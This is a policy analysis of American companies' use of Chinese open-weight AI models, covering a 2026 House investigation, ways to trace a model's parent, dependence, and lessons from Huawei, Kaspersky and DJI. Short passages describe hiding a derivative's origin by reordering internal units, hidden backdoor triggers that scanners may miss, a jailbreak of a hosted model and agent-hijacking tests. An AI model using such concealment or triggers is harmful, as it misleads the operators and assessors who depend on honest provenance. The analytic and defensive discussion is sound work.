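The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* quotes a House letter stating that Cursor, an AI coding program, has more than a million daily users. Its American maker, Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 and said it performed about as well as leading American systems for less money. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the company disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi.

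A bank whose programmers use Composer 2 has a contract with Anysphere, and its purchasing records list Cursor. Neither document has to mention Kimi, the model Composer 2 is built on, or Moonshot, its developer. The bank's customers depend on the model less directly, through software it helped write, and that code would remain even if the bank stopped using Cursor.

Knowing the parent would tell the bank what to test for, although somebody would still have to test Composer 2 itself.

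A model inventory, which works like a list of ingredients, would at least record the connection. The House report recommends one, which it calls an "AI bill of materials", according to Smalley. To help judge exposure, each entry would have to identify the exact weights, their parent, who modified them, the computers they run on, and the data and tools they can reach. An inventory depends on what suppliers know and are willing to disclose. Anysphere knew where Composer 2 came from, but a company that buys a customised model from a contractor may not know that model's origin.

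A hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file, can confirm part of an entry. A matching hash shows that a company is running an exact copy of a published model. It can't identify a derivative, because fine-tuning changes the weights, and changing even one weight produces a completely different hash.

A tester can identify a derivative's parent by comparing its weights with those of the suspected parent. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have nearly unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually makes only small changes to the parent's weights. Across a billion pairs of unrelated weights, the correlation would typically be about 0.00003 by chance, so even a correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to explain without a common origin. Someone hiding the parent could reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, but a tester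 can look for matching units and undo the reordering. The comparison becomes much harder if the developer has changed the model's structure or retrained it heavily.

A customer of a hosted product cannot compare weights and must rely on the model's answers. Related models tend to share quirks, such as unusual word choices or the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But distillation can pass on these quirks too, so a model may resemble another without containing any of its weights.

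How often such a test is right when it flags a product also depends on how common the parent model is. Suppose 2% of AI products contain Kimi, and a test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 products, it would flag 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about 27% of the flagged products would contain Kimi. That would be good enough for deciding which suppliers to question, but not for accusing one of hiding a model's origin.

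Even when a model's lineage is known, its country of origin can be unclear. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on the outputs of R1. It did the same with Meta's Llama, which produced a model with American weights and Chinese training material. Anyone writing an inventory rule for "Chinese models" would have to decide whether to include that one.

### What the House investigation found

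Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, led the House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They began in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, added DoorDash in July, and published their report on 20 November.

The committees obtained documents, written answers and briefings from the companies, and reviewed records of the companies' internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they asked about the models' origin, training data and possible distillation, and whether American companies had a good domestic alternative.

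Chinese industry experts quoted in the state-run Global Times called the request to DoorDash politically driven. The report's foreword comes from the two Republican chairmen alone, but the Democrat Ro Khanna has also expressed worry about Chinese models, in his letter about Kimi K3. The usage figures are less open to political slant than the conclusions because they come from companies that had little reason to exaggerate.

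Finding 1 is that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy", though much of this use is hard to track. The three companies' use is substantial. Besides the assistant, Airbnb runs a Qwen-based model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. IANS reports that the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs.

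Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

Three companies can't show how common such use is, particularly since the committees chose ones already linked to Chinese models. The report calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive". A survey of 400 randomly chosen companies could estimate the share to within about five percentage points if they all answered and knew which models they were running, but Composer 2 shows why some would answer incorrectly.

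According to Finding 2, users adopt the models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight model to match. Luong reports that on hosted services in January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' general index.

The chairmen were fairly sympathetic to the companies on this point. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they recognised that Chinese models offer lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few closed providers. They asked for safeguards "appropriately tailored" to sensitive uses.

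Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* agrees that people adopt these models because they are extraordinarily good, but it says that calls to restrict them cite national security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". That claim is too sweeping, because the cyber tests of GLM-5.3 provide some evidence. However, those tests concern the threat from attackers who use a model, not the risk to customers of a company like Airbnb.

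Finding 4 is the most far-reaching claim, that China deliberately distributes open weights to make the world dependent, with support from state policy and capital, and that "the monetization phase has begun". The evidence for state support is good. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also reports that leading developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment funds and subsidised computing. As evidence that dependence is the aim, it quotes researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation shows that people close to the state have thought about lock-in, but it does not show that the state ordered Alibaba or Moonshot to pursue it.

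Other motives could also explain the releases. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from an Indian think tank, lists prestige and undercutting American companies' revenue alongside a long-term plan to spread Chinese cloud services. Luong thinks it is an open question whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. A company that trails the leaders and is little known abroad also has an ordinary commercial reason to give its product away. Customers could become dependent whatever the main motive, so a government can assess dependence without knowing why the models were released.

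### How dependence builds up

A company that has just downloaded a model barely depends on the model's developer, because nobody can switch off the company's copy. Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* gives this freedom from a single provider as a main argument for open weights. Nvidia benefits when such models spread because it makes the chips that run them.

Dependence grows as the company adapts to the model. Its engineers fine-tune the weights on the company's data, tailor prompts to the model and build other software around its outputs. To replace the model, they would have to repeat much of that work and retest the whole system. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. That was a single case out of 25 model families, so the estimate is better evidence of how deeply DoorDash had built in that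 model than of how hard Chinese models are to replace in general.

As the model ages, competitors move to better ones, and researchers find flaws that the original developer may fix only in a new version. The company can keep the old weights, pay for its own repairs, switch to another model family, or accept the developer's next model on whatever terms come with it. That next model is tempting because the company's existing prompts and tools will probably need the fewest changes to work with it.

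Licence terms are getting stricter for some users. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. A company can keep using an older version under its original licence, but the developer can charge for the newer one. If switching to a rival would cost the company $2 million, the developer could charge nearly that much before switching became cheaper, unless the older version was still good enough.

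Charging large customers is normal, and American developers do it too. It becomes a security concern if the supplier's government can influence the terms, or if a hospital or power company can't manage without the new version. A licence is also hard to enforce on self-hosted weights because the developer, like the House committees, struggles to find out who runs them. Listed companies with lawyers will comply with the licence, but it won't stop criminals.

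Some customers depend more on the products and services sold around a model than on its weights. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives the weights away and creates dependence through the products it sells around them. This would apply to a ministry that got its model, cloud computing and technical support from one Chinese supplier, because the supplier could cut off everything except the downloaded files. It doesn't apply to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American infrastructure.

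Beijing could also block overseas access to future Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed such restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. It was unclear whether any restrictions would follow, and they might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or inside China.

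Moonshot and Z.ai nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that summer. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and "controllability". Such indecision fits poorly with Finding 4, because a state that wanted above all to make foreigners dependent on its models would have little reason to hesitate to supply them. It might still restrict access later, once they relied on them.

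### Dependence on American models

Customers of American closed models can lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Potkin explains that it did so because it couldn't check customers' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

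The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It argued that the technique was narrow and found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. By 7 July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

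Fable had been on general release for less than a week, so few customers can have built much around it. A similar order covering a model that foreign hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more damage, because those customers would have no copy of the model to keep using. If Beijing imposed limits on Qwen, a foreign company already running it would lose only the updates.

Other countries therefore have to weigh two kinds of dependence. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes a choice between American closed models and Chinese open-weight ones, and warns that Europeans would replace one dependence with another if they adopted the Chinese models uncritically.

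A country that builds its national model from another developer's weights still depends on that developer. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built at least partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. It also notes that many such projects would need a new base if Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best models. American open weights carry this risk as much as Chinese ones do, because any developer can decide to keep its next model closed.

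A government can measure its dependence on models more directly than by counting downloads. It can ask each essential service to run for a day without its main model, then switch to a different one and record how long that takes and what stops working. This exercise would work for Claude, Qwen or Mistral, and it would also reveal models missing from the inventory.

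## What governments learned from assessing foreign telecoms equipment, software and drones

Governments had to decide what to do about widely used foreign technology well before anyone could download a capable AI model. Britain inspected telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for a decade. The United States banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in December 2025 it closed its market to most new foreign drones, including those of the Chinese market leader DJI. The chairmen of the House investigation into Chinese models argue that AI is following the same path as Huawei and DJI. Testing that claim requires knowing what officials inspected in each case and what decided the outcome.

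### Inspecting Huawei in Britain

Huawei makes equipment such as the base stations that connect mobile phones to a network. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but it worked under the direction of the intelligence agency GCHQ and later of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). From 2014 an Oversight Board of officials, telecoms companies and Huawei reported on the centre every year.

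The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. That year they evaluated 42 products and four complete operator set-ups. They normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could keep the details from Huawei until British networks had dealt with it, as they did in 2019.

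Inspectors had a basic difficulty in showing that the code they read was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs on a base station. Binaries are very hard to read, so inspectors read the source code. Their findings apply to a network only if its binary came from that source code. To check that it did, they compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the installed file. They call a match binary equivalence.

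In 2011 HCSEC first tried to match the code it inspected to the software running on British networks. It failed because a team at Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code and the tools to build it in December 2016, and by the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. It evaluated 42 products in that year alone, so inspectors apparently still could not show that British networks were running most of the code they read. Different versions of the same product made the work harder. Four British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one.

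The inspectors found many faults, including default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that outsiders could reach in some products. In 2019 critical flaws in fixed-line equipment forced operators to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the flaws on time but, in doing so, added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. It warned that a range of attackers could exploit them.

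In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board advised that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", but in its report for 2017–18 it could give only limited assurance. Huawei's products had not necessarily deteriorated. When the number of reported flaws rose again in 2019, NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and to a few badly written components.

A government that examines one supplier closely will find more faults in its products than in those of suppliers it has barely examined. NCSC had an arrangement for close examination only with Huawei, so Britain had no equivalent reports on its competitors Ericsson and Nokia. The Oversight Board compared Huawei's work with good industry practice, so its reports can't show whether Huawei's equipment was less secure than the alternatives. CAISI at least runs American and Chinese models through many of the same tests.

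Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, overstated the board's 2019 report when he said it confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The inspectors could say what had probably caused the defects they found, but they could not rule out a backdoor they had missed, especially in binaries they had not matched to the source code. An intelligence service might not need a backdoor, because it could exploit the product's many accidental flaws.

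### Why Britain excluded Huawei in 2020

The inspectors' findings did not directly lead to Huawei's exclusion. In January 2020 NCSC advised operators to limit their use of high-risk suppliers, but it still thought it could manage the risk from some of Huawei's equipment. Then, on 15 May, the US government changed its export rules so that chipmakers anywhere needed an American licence to use American technology to make processors that Huawei had designed.

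NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or help create a chip industry that used no American tools, "a truly Herculean task". Either way, inspectors would have to assess hurried new designs, possibly made with untested tools, and might never gain confidence in them. The new American rule also threatened to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to HCSEC, Britain's main means of checking Huawei's products. The centre was affected because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US Entity List of organisations subject to American export restrictions.

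That July the British government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment, starting in 2021, and gave them until 2027 to remove what they already had (House of Commons Defence Committee, *The Security of 5G*, 2020). NCSC's analysis explains the purchase ban better than the removal order. NCSC planned to keep assessing the 5G equipment already in place, so ministers probably had other reasons as well for ordering its removal.

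NCSC also considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, but advised against it because replacing so much equipment quickly would have endangered the networks and left operators little time to defend them against other attackers. NCSC wanted to let Huawei keep supplying new fibre equipment for a transitional period. Britain had only one other established supplier of this equipment, and NCSC judged that depending on it alone would be riskier than continuing to use Huawei.

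### Removing Huawei from American networks

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee says carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later created a programme, known as "rip and replace", to pay for its removal. The programme was initially open to carriers with two million customers or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

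The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, runs the programme. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, far less than carriers claimed, and later let the agency borrow another $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026). The total of $4.98 billion is about $40 million for each of the programme's 126 projects. The FCC has since repaid the loan with money from a June 2026 radio spectrum auction, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports. The public still bears the cost, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

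By June 2026, 14 years after the House warning, carriers had finished 53 of the projects. They had finished only 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the unfinished projects had received more time.

### Kaspersky and the limits of code review

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products. Its *Binding Operational Directive 17-01* gave them 30 days to find the products and 60 days to plan their removal, and required them to begin removing the products after 90 days. The order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

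The department gave three main reasons, quoted by SecurityWeek: the software had broad access to the computers it protected, some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company to help. Kaspersky (2017) denied improper ties with any government and called the allegations "completely unfounded". At the time, the government had shown the public no evidence that Kaspersky had colluded with Russia or that its products had compromised any data, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, 22 SEPT 2017* (2017).

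Kaspersky responded by starting a transparency programme and opening centres where outsiders could review its source code and software updates. It also moved the storage of some customers' data to Switzerland.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department nonetheless banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity software to anyone in the United States. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the department based the ban on Russia's jurisdiction over the company and on the software's privileges. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has access to everything on the computer.

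The department described several ways Russia could use that access. Kaspersky could send malicious code in an update, or withhold one so that particular customers stayed exposed to a known virus. It could also tell the Russian government which computers ran vulnerable software, without changing any code.

A code review would have done little to answer these concerns. Kaspersky's software is designed to look for suspicious files and can send data about them to the company for analysis. It uses search patterns that the company can change daily. If the FSB wanted documents on a certain subject, Kaspersky could add a pattern that matched them, and the software would still work exactly as its published code specified.

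The public determination does not claim that anyone had found malicious code. It mentions the transparency programme only in a footnote about Swiss data storage, although a confidential appendix covers Kaspersky's proposals in more detail. The department accepted that the products might improve their users' security, but said the risk lay in "whether they can be used strategically to cause harm". It rejected changes to the company's American staff and operations because they would leave the links to Russia intact. Kaspersky could do very little to change the result without cutting those links.

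### DJI and the ban on new foreign drones

Tests of DJI's drones did not settle the US government's dispute over their security. In 2021 a Department of Defense report on two models for government customers found no malicious code and recommended them for use. The department then disowned the report as inaccurate and repeated that DJI's products posed potential threats to national security. The report's findings could have been correct for those two models, and the department could still have had good reason to worry about what DJI might do later.

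Congress then made exclusion the default, so DJI could lose access to the US market without anyone testing its drones. A defence law for 2025 required the FCC to add DJI and another manufacturer, Autel, to its list of banned equipment by 23 December 2025 unless a national security agency decided otherwise. Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* explains that the two companies would remain covered even if they moved production to the United States.

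On 21 December a group of agencies convened by the White House went further and found that all foreign-made drones and critical components posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC listed them the next day and says the law gave it no discretion. The listing stopped new models from getting the approval they need for sale. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also covered drones that American-owned companies made abroad.

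The published determination cites no test of any drone. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) shows that the agencies relied on the general possibility that foreign law could force a manufacturer to hand over images and location data or change a drone's behaviour through an update. They also cited security at the World Cup and the Olympics, smuggling by drug cartels, the use of drones in Ukraine and Gaza, and the need for an American drone industry. DJI complained that the government had released no information about what it used to reach its conclusion, according to Briefly's *The FCC's foreign drone ban is here*, and sued in February 2026.

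These reasons call for different remedies. Making drones in America could reduce the risk of a foreign government ordering a harmful update and would make the army less dependent on imports, but it would not stop a terrorist from buying an American drone and flying it into a stadium. Assessments of AI models have the same problem when they count misuse by criminals as a danger of a model's Chinese origin.

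The government made most of its distinctions between products after the ban. In January 2026 it exempted drones on a Pentagon list of cleared products and those with enough American content, and in June it exempted toy drones. Manufacturers can also apply for approval of a particular model. In July, FCC (2026) proposed to stop imports of older approved models with "military-grade" features, such as thermal cameras, laser mapping or the ability to fly in swarms. The proposal would exempt purchases for the federal government and let owners keep flying the drones they had. The FCC also said it would extend the January exemptions to 2028, as *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) reports.

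If a manufacturer can take over its drones through an update, the most immediate danger comes from those that police forces and power companies already use, and the ban allows these to keep flying.

### Testing a product and judging a supplier

A product test shows how one version behaves under test conditions. To judge a supplier, a government has to estimate what the company might do later, willingly or under orders, and whether it could. The two assessments can lead to different conclusions. HCSEC found Huawei's products badly made, yet NCSC was prepared to keep some of them. Commerce banned Kaspersky's products without claiming that they were ineffective against viruses.

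A judgment about a supplier can remain valid through many versions of its products, which is useful when they change quickly. The Commerce Department took almost three years to decide the Kaspersky case after the Justice Department referred it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so a process that slow could never keep up with individual models, but it could still establish who controls Z.ai and what Chinese law can require of the company.

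But such judgments are hard to disprove. No test could show that Kaspersky would refuse a future order from the FSB, or that DJI would refuse one from the Chinese government. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would exclude every foreign supplier, as the drone ban almost did at first. Other countries could also apply it to American companies, which have to obey orders from the US government. Anthropic obeyed one in June 2026, when it cut off foreign users of its newest models.

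The argument is much stronger when a government can explain how the supplier would carry out the order. The explanation was convincing in Kaspersky's case because the company had privileged access to its customers' computers and sent them new files every day. Chinese AI developers may be under as much pressure from their government as Kaspersky was from Russia's, but once a developer has published a model's weights, it has far fewer ways to use them against the people who downloaded them.

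### How downloaded weights differ

Kaspersky's update channel was central to the case against it, and a file of model weights has no such channel. A developer that receives an order from Beijing after publication can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It would have to put any sabotage into the file before release, and everyone, including CAISI, would download the same file. Kaspersky could have sent a harmful update to a single ministry and withdrawn it the next day. An AI developer would need a hidden trigger to target only that ministry. An assessor might well miss the trigger, but the evidence would remain in every copy.

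A company can recreate the update channel by accident if its software automatically fetches the newest version of a model. It can avoid this by keeping its own copy and testing each new version before switching.

The lack of an update channel also makes a model harder to repair or withdraw. NCSC could require Huawei to patch a flaw and rewrite bad code, and operators could install the result, but nobody can push a repair to every copy of a model. A government also can't end a model's use by forbidding updates, as Commerce did with Kaspersky's software. Antivirus software needs updates to catch new viruses, but a model that sorts support tickets will work just as well next year without them.

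Self-hosted weights also differ in remote access, because they give the developer no connection to the user's computer. Kaspersky's software sent data back to the company as part of its normal work, and some British operators had hired Huawei to help run their networks day to day, which NCSC wanted to end. An AI agent may have privileges as broad as an antivirus program's, but the company that installs it grants them and can take them away.

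A model hosted in China has most of the features that counted against Kaspersky. Its operator receives the customers' data, has to obey Chinese law, and can change the model for one customer without telling anyone. A government could therefore reasonably ban the hosted service and allow the same weights to be run on domestic computers.

British inspectors at HCSEC could understand Huawei's source code but struggled to show that it matched the installed binary. Open-weight models pose almost the opposite problem. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can compare hashes and confirm in minutes that they are running exactly the file that CAISI tested. But HCSEC could search source code for functions that programmers know to be unsafe, and weights contain nothing equivalent, so a clean result from a backdoor scanner is much weaker evidence than a review of readable code.

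NCSC also expected to trace each binary back to the code and the people who wrote it. For a model, that would mean tracing the weights back to the training data and training software, which Chinese developers rarely publish.

Assessors of open-weight models need less help from the supplier, though. In 2019 Huawei was late in meeting five of the 30 hardware requests and three of the 27 software requests that auditors checked, and American sanctions threatened to stop deliveries. Z.ai is on the same Entity List as Huawei, under its older name Zhipu, but CAISI still downloaded and tested its GLM-5.2 model. Assessors would lose this independence if Z.ai stopped publishing its weights.

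Another advantage of open-weight models is that they can run offline. A base station is useless without a network, and Kaspersky's software needed regular updates, but a ministry can run a model for years on a computer with no outside connection. This protects confidential documents from the developer even if the model contains a backdoor designed to send them out. A company that wants an agent to read its e-mail and browse the web can't isolate the model this way. For that company, the best comparison is the British networks, where operators limited which equipment outsiders could reach. The NCSC said such controls made Huawei's flaws harder to exploit.

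AI models are harder to find than telecoms equipment. A carrier knows where its masts are, and an agency can search its computers for programs with Kaspersky's name on them. But the 2017 order left out Kaspersky code embedded in other products, and in 2024 the Commerce Department warned that customers might not know they were running Kaspersky software that another company had relabelled. Chinese models are similarly hard to find when other products are built on them, as Cursor's Composer 2 is.

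Once someone has found a model, removing it is easier than removing telecoms equipment because nobody has to work on cell towers. DoorDash estimated that removing one deeply embedded model would take six months, while American carriers have spent years replacing Huawei's equipment and most have not finished.

### Does AI repeat the Huawei pattern?

The chairmen write in the foreword to their report that the United States "has seen this movie before". They describe a pattern in which a foreign product arrives at a price American companies cannot match, customers adopt it because it works, and Washington reacts only when removing it has become slow and expensive. They think the stakes are higher with AI models because people can rename them and build them into other products.

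The first part of the comparison is sound, because Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models for much the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei. Both groups of early buyers acted sensibly from their own point of view, and neither had to bear the wider risk. The chairmen are also right that model derivatives are harder to trace than equipment.

Their argument about removal is weaker. They warn that replacing models "can take months of work", whereas replacing Huawei's equipment took years and nearly $5 billion. By their own account, a company can replace a model faster than a carrier can replace a base station. The total cost could still be high if thousands of companies had to switch at once, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. Without one, a government can learn very little from the $5 billion figure about what a later ban on Chinese models would cost.

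Open-weight models also differ from Huawei's equipment in how the danger arises. Huawei's equipment carried other people's calls and data, needed the company's support, and could give an attacker control of part of a national network. A downloaded model in a customer support centre has none of those features unless its user connects it to something important. The Huawei case is therefore a much stronger argument for strict rules on AI agents in power grids and government networks than for restrictions on every use of Chinese open-weight models.

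The precedents offer almost no guidance on misuse. Once a carrier has removed its Huawei equipment, that equipment can no longer endanger its network. The chairmen discuss GLM-5.3's cyber skills in the same foreword as Huawei and DJI, but if every American company deleted the model, criminals would still have their copies and could use them against those companies.

They also conclude from the earlier cases that the warnings came early and the response "far too late". Britain's experience complicates this conclusion. By 2019, British officials had been managing Huawei's presence for 16 years and inspecting its code for nine, yet Britain still ended up ordering its removal. Britain had taken the warnings seriously but decided that it could manage the risk, and American sanctions then upset that plan.

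A shortage of alternative suppliers limited what Britain could do about Huawei at every stage. Its mobile networks had three major suppliers and its fibre networks had two, so excluding Huawei left very little choice. Buyers of AI models have more options, including several closed American models and open-weight models from OpenAI and Mistral, but the House committees found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. If that remains true, a company that has to give up Qwen will probably pay more or accept a weaker model.

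## How assessments become decisions, and who can trust them

Once a government has assessed a foreign model, it can do anything from publishing a warning to trying to stop people from downloading the weights. These measures need different kinds of evidence, and some don't require testing the model. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, with the US position on each in late November 2026.

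| Measure | What would justify it | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | A specific weakness or dangerous skill, with advice on what to do about it | Three security agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Ban on government devices | Evidence of where a service sends data and who can demand it | In force for DeepSeek |
| Procurement and contractor rules | A fault that matters for government work, or a supplier with both a motive and a means to do harm | In force for DeepSeek, with a bill pending on all Chinese models |
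| Disclosure duty | A reason customers need to know, and a way for companies to find out | Under discussion |
| Trade listing | Conduct by the company, such as work for an army | Z.ai listed, others considered |
| Limits on hosting or distribution | A grave danger that the limit would actually reduce | None |

### Warnings, trade listings and limits on hosting

An advisory is the easiest measure to base on a test result. CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 would support a warning against letting agents built on that model read e-mail from strangers. The agency could withdraw the warning when a better version came out. CNAS wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, to publish alerts on Chinese models. It also wants the Commerce Department to set out how cloud companies should test models from developers they don't trust.

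A trade listing depends on what a company has done, which a benchmark can't measure. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios reporting, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. The list mainly restricts what companies may export to a listed firm, so a listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips. The article overstates the effect when it says a listing would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still download its models. The evidence for a listing would be something like military ties, and the House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

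Limits on hosting would bar American cloud companies from running Chinese weights, or platforms such as Hugging Face from distributing them. The government would have to show that these limits reduced the danger, which is difficult when criminals can use copies kept abroad. Law-abiding users would lose more than criminals. Airbnb, for example, runs its Chinese models through American providers, which keeps customers' data away from the developer. If a hosting ban led smaller companies to use a Chinese developer's own service instead, it would increase the risk to their data.

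### The First Amendment

An American ban on publishing or downloading weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects both speech and the right to receive it. Z.ai could probably not bring the challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the amendment. Hugging Face or an American who wanted to download the model could. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

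Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. But researchers do study and exchange weights, and most of what a language model produces is text.

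Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The government could make the same argument about a model that builds exploits. It would have to show that a ban served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. That would be hard if people used the model mostly for ordinary writing and programming and copies were already on computers around the world.

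The reason for a ban would affect its chances in court. If the government banned a model for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives, it would be punishing a viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. In January 2025 the Supreme Court relied on the government's concern about data collection when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. That reasoning supports action against DeepSeek's app much better than against the model's weights, which send no data to anyone.

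The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology, which it used against Kaspersky, rest on a 1977 emergency law. Since 1988 that law has exempted "information or informational materials" from the president's control. Two federal courts relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, and a judge might also apply it to model weights. Congress could write a new law without the exemption, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

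The government is much freer to decide what runs on its own computers than what runs on everyone else's. This is one reason procurement rules are a more likely response than a general ban.

### What other governments did about DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, citing cross-border data transfers and the risk of leaks. On 4 February, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems, citing the amount of data DeepSeek collected and a foreign government's power to demand it.

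South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers that February over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's privacy regulator also had new downloads of the app suspended for about two months. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was transferring Germans' data to China without the protection European law requires.

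All five governments were responding to how the hosted service handled data. Officials could learn most of what they needed from the company's privacy policy, the location of its servers and Chinese law. The Italian and German regulators did not stop anyone from running R1 on their own computers. The Australian order covered DeepSeek's "products", which might include the weights, but the stated reasons don't apply to a self-hosted copy. CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek with American models only at the end of September, so none of these governments could have cited it.

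### The American order against DeepSeek

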